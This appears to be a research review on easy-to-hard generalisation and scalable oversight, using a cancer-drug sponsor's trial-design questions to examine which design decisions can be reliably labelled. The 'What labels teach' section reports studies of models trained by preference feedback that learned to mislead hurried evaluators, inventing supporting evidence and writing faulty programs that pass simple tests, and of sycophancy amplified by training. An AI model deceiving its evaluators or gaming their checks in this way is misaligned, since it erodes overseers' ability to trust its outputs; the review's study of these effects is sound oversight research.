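# Easy-to-hard generalisation for recommendations experts cannot check, with clinical trial design as the case

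## The problem of supervising recommendations that experts cannot check

Easy-to-hard generalisation is a method of training artificial intelligence (AI) models for work that people cannot reliably check. Developers train a model on examples whose answers people can judge, then rely on it to do well on examples people cannot judge. It comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model a good training signal when people find it hard to tell whether its output is right. Most experiments so far use exam questions, mathematics or code. The method would be useful in clinical trial design, where experts often disagree and mistakes can seriously harm patients. But no published study appears to have trained a model on easy trial-design decisions and tested it on designs that experts cannot judge, so any claim that the existing results extend to trials is an inference.

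### A sponsor with four questions

Suppose a company is sponsoring a trial of a new cancer drug. The drug is a daily tablet whose worst side effects may take weeks to appear, and a standard treatment for the cancer already exists. The company describes this to a language model and asks it to recommend a dose-finding method, an endpoint, a comparator and a sample size.

Drug trials generally run in three phases. In cancer, phase I is used to find a suitable dose, and trials that do this are called dose-finding trials. Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and phase III compares it with existing treatment in a larger group. A trial's arms are the groups of patients who receive different treatments, and the comparator is whatever the drug is tested against. An endpoint is the quantity, fixed in advance, used to judge a treatment, such as how long patients live or how long a tumour goes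 without growing. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. More patients give more power, so the sample size depends on how small an effect the sponsor wants to detect and what risk of missing it they will accept.

Competent people would answer the sponsor differently. Even on the first question, *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that several methods can be reasonable for the same trial. Past practice does not settle the matter either, because both the methods and the aim have changed. Statisticians have moved from the old 3+3 design, which treats patients three at a time and raises the dose if few of them suffer serious harm, to methods that make fuller use of the data as they come in. Under Project Optimus, the US Food and Drug Administration has turned early cancer trials away from the highest tolerable dose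 and towards the dose that best combines safety with benefit. Most recorded trials therefore show how to design well for an aim that the regulator has since replaced. For *TrialDesignBench*, experts validated a reference design for each of 617 early cancer trials, and none of the five language models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, matched the reference. The paper also warns that its reference is one expert workflow, not a unique gold standard.

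Running the trial would not settle the argument over its design, because the sponsor tries only one design and never sees what results the others would have produced. If the trial fails, the cause could be either the drug or the design.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. In a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, experts reliably agree on what is correct. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, though people may still judge it well. For example, it is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can recognise one. The paper's concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It is about AI safety research, so placing trial design on the scale from crisp to fuzzy is an inference, and the sponsor's four questions may fall at different points on it. Disagreement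 among experts does not by itself show that their judgement is systematically flawed. A panel can average away much of the error if its members err in different directions, but their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right if they all share a mistaken habit.

### What labels teach

A label is the answer or score attached to an example, used to train or test a model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) outlines the three stages of a standard training process. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of unlabelled writing. Developers then fine-tune it on prompts paired with good responses, which serve as the labels. In preference training, people compare two responses and mark the better one. Asking a person about every response would cost too much, so developers often train a second model, called a judge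 model (usually "reward model" in the technical literature), to predict people's verdicts. They then adjust the first model until its responses score well with the judge.

An answer can score highly and still be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it correct, and what rating a judge model predicts the person will give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for preference training with a judge model, optimises the predicted rating. If fluent but wrong arguments persuade raters, the judge model learns to score such arguments highly, and training makes them more common.

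Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the arithmetic for one kind of error, sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's belief when the belief is wrong. In the usual statistical model of comparisons, the judge's scores *r* satisfy

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Idealised training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where β is the strength of the training. As an invented example, suppose the sponsor's question contains a mistaken assumption, the model originally goes along with it half the time, and 60% of the time raters prefer the answer that goes along. If nothing else about the answers affects their scores, each unit of β multiplies the odds of going along by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The model then goes along 60% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 5. The shift is close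 to zero when nearly all of the model's original answers agree. It matters most when the model starts out divided, as may well be the case on contested design questions.

Wen and colleagues tested for the effect in people. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes each to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten students ten minutes to judge a program. Preference training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The trained models had selected or invented supporting evidence, and had written faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' simple tests. The models were small and the evaluators hurried, whereas a biostatistician may spend days on a protocol, so the figures should not be applied to trials. But Wen and colleagues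 could count the errors only because they had an answer key, which the sponsor of a trial does not have.

Researchers disagree about how much the ratings contribute to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that people and judge models sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues tested three open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the fine-tuned versions already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy that the models had after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that whether ratings favour or penalise sycophancy, and how strongly, depends on the validity of the user's claim,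 the subject and the instructions to raters.

These findings are compatible. Shapira and colleagues show the effect of training on biased ratings, and Yang and colleagues show that in three fairly small models most of the sycophancy was present before that training. Neither study measured quite what Wen and colleagues did, which was how persuasive wrong answers are to a judge who has stated no opinion. Replacing ratings with expert-written designs would not solve the sponsor's problem, since a model trained on those designs can learn to imitate the experts' mistakes.

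### The easy set and the hard set

If labels on the real question are unreliable, developers can train on other questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) defines easy-to-hard generalisation as performance on hard test data after training only on easy data. The paper calls examples easy if people can label them reliably. The hard examples come from the task that matters, and people cannot label them reliably. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem in the same way, with labels for the easy examples and none for the hard ones.

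A task is "easy" here if its answer is easy to label correctly, however much effort the task takes the model. A long calculation with every input given is easy because software can confirm the result, while a one-line question about which endpoint best reflects what patients gain may be hard.

Hase and colleagues list several marks of a hard example. It may call for special training or take people longer, and people may feel less sure of their answer. Experts may disagree about the answer while agreeing that one exists. The only reliable way to find the answer may be slow and costly, like an experiment. The sponsor's request has nearly all of these marks. Hiring better experts helps less than one might hope. Hase and colleagues note that people with doctorates, or studying for them, can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong, even though those problems have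 objective answers.

For the sponsor, an easy set might contain sample-size calculations with all the assumptions stated, or protocols with a mistake that any trial statistician would catch. The hard set is the sponsor's actual request. Bowkis and colleagues call the model's intended job (recommend a good design for this drug) the true task, and the related job with better labels (find the mistake in that protocol) the training proxy. They also point out that nobody can directly measure how well training on the proxy carries over to the true task, because that would require the labels that are missing.

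### Drawing knowledge out and putting it in

The case for expecting any carry-over rests on the idea that the pretrained model already has the relevant knowledge, and the easy examples only teach it which kind of answer people want. This can be called the elicitation hypothesis. Hase and colleagues suggest it as the explanation for their results, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reason similarly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A model's pretraining text includes statistics textbooks and regulators' guidance, but also press releases and confident bad advice. Given a question about endpoints, the model could imitate any of these. Training it on a few hundred correct answers to easy questions would make careful, correct answers more likely. If the same change occurs on hard questions, the easy labels improve those answers too.

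A user normally sees only a model's output, so what the model knows has to be defined separately. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge by how often a scoring method based on the model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. It compares scores taken from the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). Over about 1,700 factual questions, the probe did better in all three models tested, by a relative 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for one model and only 14% for another. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A model can therefore encode correct answers that it does not output. But the questions asked for facts such as who wrote a book or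 which label released a record, which are very different from a judgement about a trial's comparator.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) give more direct support in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how long an added program must be for a pretrained model to reach a given score on a task. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and for some of them a program of 151 kilobytes (about the size of one photograph) was enough for strong performance. Critics had objected that scores on many tasks keep rising with much more training, which would be odd if the pretrained model already had the skill. That objection still has some force, because pretrained models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before their scores levelled off. Brief training on easy examples might therefore get the sponsor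 a respectable answer that is still well short of the best one the model could give.

Teaching a model something it lacks works quite differently. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. In the first pass or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, but there was no such drop when it was trained on known facts alone. The facts were also isolated, so learning one did not help with the next. If the delayed side effects of the sponsor's drug appear nowhere in the model's pretraining text, no number of easy design exercises will teach the model about them, and the sponsor has to include the data in the question.

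It is hard to tell in advance whether training will elicit an ability the model already has or teach it a new one, because a model with a latent ability and a model without it can fail the same test in the same way. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* and propose a measure to estimate how much usable information training adds to the model. It adds up, over the training examples, how much worse the model predicted each label when it first saw the example than the trained model predicts labels for new examples. They expect this total to grow differently with more data when training elicits an ability than when it teaches one. The calculation needs new labelled examples of the same kind as the training data, so the sponsor could run it only on the easy set.

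If most recorded trials reflect superseded aims, as Tang and colleagues argue, then much of what a model has learned about trial design is probably old practice. Easy examples might then elicit what trialists used to do as readily as what they should do now. Burns and colleagues caution more generally that current models' abilities may be artificially easy to elicit in experiments, because the models saw plenty of human-level work in pretraining. Knowledge beyond the human level could be harder to elicit.

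### Where the idea came from

Hase and colleagues trace the scalable oversight problem to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, which asked how to reward a system properly when its outputs are hard to assess. A 2021 proposal applied the question to existing models, using the example of health advice from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, possibly enough to give better advice than strangers on an internet forum, but by default it tended to imitate them. The problem was how people who knew less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

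The proposal suggested studying this by "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which the model's ability falls between that of two groups of people, then look for a way for the less expert group to supervise the model as well as the more expert group would. At the end, the more expert group provides the answers used to check whether this worked. The sponsor has no group with greater expertise to provide those answers.

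Easy-to-hard generalisation is one of several responses. Another is to train a strong model on weak labels for the hard set and hope that it does better than those labels, which is the setting that Burns and colleagues mainly study. Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a search finds a set of the model's own answers that is logically consistent and mutually predictable, and the model then trains on that set. Debate and decomposition are meant to improve the supervision. In debate, models argue opposite sides before a human judge, while decomposition splits a question into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues also see a use for such protocols alongside easy-to-hard training, to check whether what a model learned on the proxy has carried over to the true task.

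## Which parts of a trial design can be labelled

Easy-to-hard training needs some reliable labels, and the decisions in a trial design differ in where labels could come from. Some decisions have an answer that can be calculated from stated inputs. Experts have written rules for others, and anyone who knows the rules can tell whether a design follows them. Some depend on a forecast, such as how well the drug will work or how quickly patients will join, and the trial itself provides evidence on the forecast years later. The rest are choices between whole designs, such as two with different endpoints, and nobody learns which was better because the sponsor runs only one. These categories are rough because a single question, such as the sponsor's question about sample size, can involve more than one kind of decision.

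### A calculation with a guess inside it

Suppose the sponsor's drug gets as far as a comparison with the standard treatment. The sponsor expects tumours to shrink by a set amount (a "response") in 45% of patients on the drug and 30% on the standard treatment. It wants 80% power and a two-sided significance level of 5%, which means that if the treatments were equally good, the trial would still declare a difference, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. A standard approximation for the number of patients in each arm is

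n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates, and z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power. The answer is 2.80² × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 patients per arm. Other formulas give a few more or fewer, but software can confirm the figure in a second.

Now suppose the drug's true response rate is 40%. With 160 patients per arm, the observed difference has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 5.3 percentage points, so it must exceed about 10.4 points to be significant. The true difference is 10 points, so the trial's power, its chance of reaching significance, is about 47% instead of 80%. Power is similar if the drug does achieve 45% but the standard treatment achieves 35%.

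A checker can label a sample-size calculation right or wrong, but not the treatment effect it assumes. Three advisers who expected response rates of 40%, 45% and 50% would recommend about 350, 160 and 90 patients per arm, and the checker would have to mark all three calculations right.

Statisticians disagree even about what the assumed effect should represent. Wong (2023), in *Minimum important difference is minimally important in sample size calculations*, argues that when a trial tests whether a treatment has any benefit, planners should enter a realistic estimate of the true benefit, because true power depends on the true benefit. Wong says it is widely but mistakenly believed that the assumed effect in such trials should be the smallest benefit worth having, which planners should use only to decide whether to run the trial.

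AI tools can already help a great deal when the inputs are given. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested PowerGPT, a system that connects a language model to statistical software. The study randomly assigned 36 people at two American universities either to use PowerGPT or to work without AI, using textbooks, ordinary software and web searches. For each of eight problems, participants had to name the right statistical test and find the smallest adequate sample size. Of the sample sizes they completed, 94% were correct with PowerGPT and 55% without it. These labels are highly reliable, because three experienced statisticians had independently reviewed the answers and agreed on every one.

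PowerGPT also suggests "reasonable assumptions" to users who cannot supply an effect size. These suggestions are guesses, so they cannot be graded against an answer key for calculations. A user might easily miss the difference, since guesses and calculations appear in the same conversation.

Records of past trials provide another kind of label. *TRIALPANORAMA* (2025) is a database of about 1.66 million trial records, with a set of tests built from it. In the sample-size test, a model is given a trial's target conditions, treatments and primary outcomes, and has to come within 20% of the number of patients in the protocol or publication. The best of five models did so for only 25% of trials. The paper attributes this to weak statistical grounding. But the inputs it lists don't include the effect the sponsor assumed, so a model may have had to guess it. In the example above, the advisers who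 expected 40% and 50% would both fail this test even if their arithmetic was correct. The label records what the sponsor did, so a model that recommended a better-founded number would be marked wrong if that number was more than 20% away. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are too old for their scores to be good evidence of current ability.

### Evidence that arrives after the trial

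Once a trial ends, its result can be compared with the effect its planners assumed. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, made this comparison for 50 trials that one Dutch ethics committee had approved between 2015 and 2018. In 40 of them, the planners had assumed a larger effect than the trial found. On a common scale, the median effect was 0.60 in the plans and 0.43 in the results. If planners' assumptions were right on average, only about half the results would fall below them by chance. The study also cites earlier work that found the same kind of optimism in about 82% of cardiovascular trials in leading journals.

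The committee's comments may be more informative for anyone who wants to collect expert labels. The committee commented on the sample size in nine of the 50 trials. Five of those nine had possible calculation errors, and the committee asked the investigators to justify their numbers in only three. Yet 23 of the final protocols did not include a source for the assumed effect. Ethics review brought the assumed effect meaningfully closer to the eventual result in just one trial, where the investigators had corrected a calculation error. The reviewers caught mistakes that have a right answer but mostly did not question the assumed effect. A model trained on such comments could become good at checking calculations but learn very little about whether an assumed effect is plausible. This inference rests on one committee's work some years ago, and other reviewers may be more demanding.

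A developer could label old assumptions with the effects that trials later observed, but these labels would be slow to arrive and noisy. Most of the Dutch trials finished or stopped early between 2016 and 2024, and follow-up in two was still going on. In the sponsor's example, 160 patients per arm would leave a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points on either side of the observed difference, so a single trial could not reliably distinguish a drug with a 40% response rate from one with 45%.

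The choice of trials matters as much as the noise. In *Magnitude of effect and sample size justification in trials*, Nadler, Wilson and colleagues (2024) studied the trials behind American approvals of drugs for solid tumours from 2015 to 2019. Of the 91 endpoints they could assess, 54 showed a larger effect than planners had assumed and 22 a smaller one, which is nearly the reverse of the Dutch pattern. Selection is an obvious explanation, because a disappointing trial is unlikely to lead to approval. It may not be the whole explanation, because Jansen and colleagues also found little typical overestimation in industry-sponsored trials and in cancer trials, though they had only seven cancer trials. A developer who took labels only from approved drugs would teach a model that sponsors generally underestimate their drugs' effects.

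Better statistical methods would not remove the dependence on assumptions. *The Impact of Design Misspecifications on Survival Outcomes in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Ou, Zemla and Le-Rademacher, 2025) examined randomised trials that measure the time until an event such as death. It found that wrong design assumptions could change a trial's power considerably and had similar effects on all the analysis methods it compared.

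Whether a trial finishes is another label that arrives late. *TRIALPANORAMA* tested whether models could predict completion from the protocol, and they scored between 51% and 59%, where guessing would score 50%. A trial can stop for reasons that have little to do with its design, so completion is weak evidence that the design was good.

### Rules that change when the aim changes

Experts have written down much of what they know about the sponsor's dose-finding question, but the rules depend on what the trial is for. Cancer drugs used to be mainly chemotherapies that poison dividing cells. Higher doses usually had more effect, and patients with few alternatives would accept severe harm, so early trials looked for the maximum tolerated dose and watched each small group of patients for only a short time.

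*Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains why that aim no longer fits. Most newer cancer drugs act on a particular molecular pathway, and a lower dose may work about as well as the maximum with less harm. Patients may also take these drugs for months or years, and mild but persistent diarrhoea matters much more over a year than over three weeks. The web page for *Project Optimus*, the FDA initiative behind the guidance, adds that a badly chosen dose can make patients give up a drug that was helping them, or cause lasting harm that rules out later treatments.

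The FDA therefore recommends comparing several doses before approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. Waiting until after approval could expose many patients to a poor dose, and a comparison may be hard to complete once doctors can prescribe the drug. The trial need not be large enough to prove one dose statistically superior to another. This advice is not binding, though the agency may halt a trial if the sponsor has not justified its dose. The FDA (2024) announced the final text, which replaced a draft from January 2023.

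A label that means "follows the guidance" is fairly reliable on the day an expert assigns it, but it can become wrong when the guidance changes. For this reason, Tang and colleagues chose not to use historical designs as the answers in *TrialDesignBench*. They argue that old records are still useful for training a model to match patients to trials, because regulatory change hardly affects which matches are correct.

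### TrialDesignBench and its decision tree

Tang and colleagues began with about 70,810 trial records and kept the early cancer trials that aimed to find a dose and had both a publication and a posted protocol, which left the 617 trials. They turned the experts' way of working into a decision tree rather than asking experts for an overall opinion on each trial. The tree's first branches depend on whether the trial is really a dose-finding trial, and whether its goal is the maximum tolerated dose or the best balance of benefit and harm. Others depend on whether the trial varies the dose of one drug or of a combination, whether it tracks one kind of serious side effect or several, and whether side effects may come too late to wait for. Each path ends in a class of similar methods. Experienced trial statisticians then reviewed the resulting recommendations.

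The rule for late side effects shows how detailed the tree is, and it bears directly on the sponsor's tablet. Suppose doctors must watch each patient for 42 days for serious side effects. If the protocol requires everyone to complete the 42 days before the next dose starts, the tree recommends an ordinary method. If the protocol allows the next dose to start sooner, the tree recommends a "time-to-event" method, which can use patients whose observation is incomplete. If the protocol doesn't specify either, the rule divides the 42 days by the average gap between new patients, and the tree recommends a time-to-event method if the result is four or more. One patient every ten days gives 4.2, and one every twelve days gives 3.5. Even this codified rule therefore depends on a forecast of recruitment, and a small error in the forecast can change the label.

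The five models in the test were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5, o3, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. Tang and colleagues varied what the models could see. The basic context was a short account of the trial's background, rationale and aims. Trial attributes were details that the records and protocols state, such as the definition of a serious side effect. Design factors were facts that an expert would have to work out, such as whether the trial really varies a combination of drugs. Some conditions also supplied the decision tree. There the model answered each question in turn, and a program followed the answers to a recommendation. A recommendation counted as correct if it fell in the same class as the reference. Balanced accuracy, the main measure, is the average of the success rates in each class, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The averages over the five models were:

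| What the models received | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic context | 0.436 | 0.225 |
| Context and trial attributes | 0.614 | 0.307 |
| Context, attributes and design factors | 0.806 | 0.531 |
| Context, attributes and decision tree | 0.715 | 0.547 |
| Context, attributes, design factors and decision tree | 0.868 | 0.728 |

Plain accuracy overstates how well the models did, because about 69% of the trials belong to a single class, the standard methods for finding a maximum tolerated dose of one drug. A program that always gave that answer would beat the average model in the first two conditions. Balanced accuracy corrects for this, but three of the classes contain only six trials between them, and two of those have one trial each, so a single answer can noticeably change a model's score. The size of the rise from 0.225 to 0.728 is therefore less certain than its direction,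 which looks solid because all five models improved on every measure when they received the design factors, and again when they received the tree instead.

The last condition gave Claude Opus 5 most of what it needed to reproduce the reference answers, which came from the same factors and tree. It reached 95.5% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.764, so it still did much worse on the unusual trials.

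Most mistakes came from working out facts that the documents do not state. The question about late side effects produced more wrong answers than all the others combined. Models disagreed with the reference on it 26% of the time when they had the tree but not the design factors, and 12% when they had both. On the question about combinations, models recognised only 20% to 45% of the true combinations, depending on the model, but overall disagreement was under 3% because so few trials vary a combination. Models sometimes made the opposite mistake when a trial added a new drug to a standard treatment whose dose was already known, treating it as a search over two doses and recommending a combination method.

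People can also find it hard to tell combination trials from single-drug trials. The first round of labelling marked 51 trials as combinations, but when the experts rechecked them, they moved 31 to the single-drug class. People can misapply a rule even when experts have written it down, and the first-round labels would have taught a model the wrong answer for most of those 51 trials.

### What a reference answer stands for

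Experts chose the method by current standards, so the *TrialDesignBench* labels are closer to "good design" than a record of past practice is. Three features limit how much closer they are.

The tree still takes each trial's aim from the objective stated in the old record, so only six of the 617 reference designs aim for the best balance of benefit and harm. Most of the others are good modern designs for finding the maximum tolerated dose, which is often no longer the right aim for a sponsor. A model could score very well on this benchmark with almost no practice at designing the kind of trial the FDA now wants.

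Most of the references also come from one family of methods. For 59% of the trials, the reference is the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which compares the rate of serious side effects at the current dose with limits calculated in advance, and raises, keeps or lowers the dose accordingly. Every other recommended design is either a variant of BOIN or the older 3+3, which the rules reserve for trials with at most two dose levels. Ying Yuan, who co-wrote the benchmark, helped to develop BOIN, and the tree draws on a textbook he co-wrote. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove bias. The FDA designated BOIN as fit for purpose in 2021, and a model that recommends a competing design from the same class still gets full credit.

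Finally, nobody has checked the reference designs against what happens to patients. The labels mean only that experts agreed these designs meet contemporary standards. That may be enough for an easy set. A developer could take the questions in the tree one at a time, keep those on which experts agree after a second look, and have a few thousand fairly reliable examples. It is not known whether training on them would improve a model's judgement about a trial that the tree does not cover.

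### Labels from what sponsors wrote

Eligibility criteria, the rules on who may join a trial, are harder to label because no formula determines how strict they should be. Strict criteria protect vulnerable patients and make results cleaner, but they slow recruitment and leave doctors unsure whether the results apply to ordinary patients. Two recent projects take their labels, in different ways, from the criteria that sponsors wrote.

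*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) uses protocol amendments, the formal changes that sponsors make to a trial's plan. It cites earlier studies which found that 76% of protocols have at least one amendment, that 53% change the eligibility criteria, and that one amendment to a phase III trial costs a median of $535,000. Each example in *RECITE* consists of the original criteria, the amendment document and the sponsor's revised criteria. The model receives the first two and has to produce the third. The full set has 11,913 examples from 5,735 trials. These are only about 1% of the trials in the American registry because few trials post the documents.

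The study tested fifteen model configurations on 3,116 of the examples. GPT-4o scored each revision from 0, for no overlap with the sponsor's revision, to 4, for full equivalence. The best models averaged about 3. GPT-4o's own revisions scored 3 or more in 75% of all cases and in 68% of cases where the sponsor had made a substantial change. Ten human experts checked a sample of GPT-4o's scores. On the five-point scale, its scores matched theirs about as well as the experts' scores matched one another, but agreement was much weaker on whether a revision was acceptable. Because GPT-4o scored its own revisions, its lead over the other models deserves little weight.

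These scores measure how faithfully a model carries out a change that the document describes. This skill is useful and has a fairly clear label, but it tests reading and editing. An amendment has one advantage over an original protocol as evidence of good design, because the sponsor may have made it after seeing the trial in operation. But amendments are also biased, since a sponsor who cannot find enough patients has a strong reason to loosen the criteria, whether or not this is better for the patients or the science. A model trained on many such amendments might learn that loosening is nearly always right.

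Relaxing an eligibility criterion may often be right. Ro and Abbasi-Asl cite an earlier study, *Trial Pathfinder*, which found that relaxing common exclusions did not make the estimated benefit of treatment worse. That kind of finding is evidence about the quality of a criterion, which an amendment alone does not provide. Separately, they matched published recommendations for broader criteria to 41 registered trials. One of the source papers estimated that broader criteria for liver cancer trials would raise the share of eligible patients from 13% to 32%. But Ro and Abbasi-Asl did not compare such estimates with actual enrolment in the matched trials, and they ask readers to take only the direction seriously.

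In *POET*, Das, Kero and colleagues (2026) hide one criterion from a registered trial and ask a model to supply it from the rest. They used 1,235 criteria from 344 trials in ten diseases. In the guided version, they also tell the model the general category of the missing criterion, such as laboratory results. A judge model then rates how similar the model's first suggestion is to the original, from 0 to 3. For GPT-4.1, guidance raised the average from 0.54 to 1.39. Rare criteria scored lowest, at 0.15 without guidance and 0.50 with it.

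The label here is whatever criterion the original trial used. In one of the paper's examples, an HIV trial had required a count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, below 250. The guided model proposed a count above 100, which Das and colleagues present as a good match. The two ranges overlap, but the original criterion selects patients with weakened immune systems, while the proposed one excludes those with the weakest. Similar wording doesn't establish which patients the trial should have studied, and scoring by similarity could penalise a model for improving on the original. Rare criteria are especially hard to judge, because an unusual criterion may reflect careful thought about a particular drug or just one sponsor's habit, and the record rarely shows which.

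The paper reports that clinicians' ratings supported the judge model's. Two clinicians rated 200 suggestions and agreed on 145, and the judge gave the same score as they did on 77% of those. Leaving out the disputed cases probably makes the judge look better than it is, and those cases are the ones most like the sponsor's problem. The clinicians were also rating similarity to the original criterion, so their agreement is not evidence that the criterion was good.

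### Choices between whole designs

The sponsor's endpoint and comparator have the weakest labels. Regulators' rules can exclude some options, and a statistician can spot an endpoint that the trial will be too short to measure. For the remaining options, the records contain only what each sponsor chose. *TRIALPANORAMA* turns these choices into a multiple-choice test in which the wrong answers come from similar trials. The best model picked the registered endpoint 69% of the time. But an endpoint from a similar trial might be a good choice, or a better one, and the test would still mark it wrong.

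Simulation can supply some of the missing labels. A statistician can specify how likely side effects are at each dose, simulate thousands of trials with each dose-finding method, and count how often each method picks the right dose. No sponsor could afford to make this comparison with real trials, and the count is a reliable label for the specified scenario. Simulation does not help with choosing the scenario, which may be most of the problem for a drug whose side effects appear late and in an unfamiliar pattern. It also cannot determine whether patients would prefer two more months of life to a year with fewer side effects, and the choice of endpoint depends partly on this preference.

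The sources of labels for the sponsor's main decisions compare as follows.

| Decision | Source of the label | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size, with all inputs stated | Calculation, as in the problems that Lu and colleagues set | None | Any error in the inputs carries through |
| Sample size, without the assumed effect | The number in a past trial's records, as in *TRIALPANORAMA* | None for old trials | Repeats past sponsors' optimism |
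| Assumed effect | The effect that the trial later observes | Years | Chance variation; approved drugs look too good |
| Dose-finding method | Expert rules, as in Tang and colleagues' decision tree | None, until the rules change | One school's preferences; aims taken from old trials |
| Changes to eligibility criteria | Protocol amendments, as in *RECITE* | Months to years | Sponsors' need to recruit faster |
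| Original eligibility criteria | Registered criteria, as in *POET* | None for old trials | Favours common practice over better ideas |
| Performance of a method in a stated scenario | Simulation | Hours to days | The choice of scenarios |
| Best endpoint or comparator | None; records show only the sponsor's choice | Never arrives | Convention and past approvals |

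## Choosing the easy examples and judging how far they carry

No one knows how far training on the labelled parts of trial design would carry over to the sponsor's actual request. Researchers have measured carry-over for exam questions, mathematics and chess, where they can look up the answers to the hard problems. Their results conflict, and the likely reasons affect which examples a developer should choose.

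### A score for carry-over

Hase and colleagues measure carry-over with the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), which compares three versions of a model on the same hard test. The "untrained" version has been through pretraining but has seen no labelled examples of the task. The second version has learned from easy examples, and the third from hard examples with correct labels. Then

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

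Suppose the three versions score 60, 72 and 75. Hard labels add 15 points and easy labels add 12, so the SGR is 12/15, or 80%. An SGR of zero means the easy examples made no difference on the hard test, and a negative SGR means they lowered the score, provided hard labels would have raised it.

SGR is a relative measure. In this example, the model trained on easy examples still gets 28% of the hard questions wrong, and a model trained on perfect hard labels gets 25% wrong. A sponsor who hears "80%" could easily mistake it for the share of recommendations that are right.

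The ratio also becomes unstable when the hard labels add little. For example, scores of 73, 74 and 75 give an SGR of 50%. On a test of 300 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, yet if chance moves the middle score by one point, the SGR becomes 0% or 100%. If the model trained on hard examples happens to score 72.5 instead of 75, the SGR is −200%, even though the easy examples helped. Giving all three versions the same questions removes only some of this noise. The problem is likely to get worse as models improve, because labels can add less to a model that already does well when simply asked.

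Calculating an SGR requires one set of labels for hard examples to train the third version and another to score all three. Nobody has either set for the sponsor's choice of endpoint. Bowkis and colleagues observe that developers would not need to evaluate the hard task if they could predict how training generalises. Experiments on tasks with known answers are useful to the sponsor mainly for making such predictions.

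### Ten easy questions

Hase and colleagues found that easy examples worked almost as well as hard ones. They used four public sets of questions and seven measures of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, thinking skill required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how poorly smaller models predicted the answer. These measures correlated only weakly with one another, so "hard" meant rather different things in different tests.

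The training was light. In the main experiments, the researchers simply put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), and left the parameters alone. They also trained probes and small add-on modules on 160 examples. The main results for the prompted model include these:

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test | SGR, with 95% interval |
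|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 (1,588 questions) | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| Mathematics and science | High school | College (603 questions) | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| Yes/no trivia | One or two facts to combine | Four or five facts (427 questions) | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| Arithmetic word problems | Two or three steps | Six to eleven steps (333 questions) | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

The paper's main finding is that SGR usually falls between 70% and 100%. That range describes the central estimates, and only the school science results are precise. The trivia interval runs from below zero to well above 100%, so this test alone cannot rule out that easy examples were useless or that they were better than hard ones. The stronger evidence for strong carry-over is the similar pattern across datasets, training methods and models.

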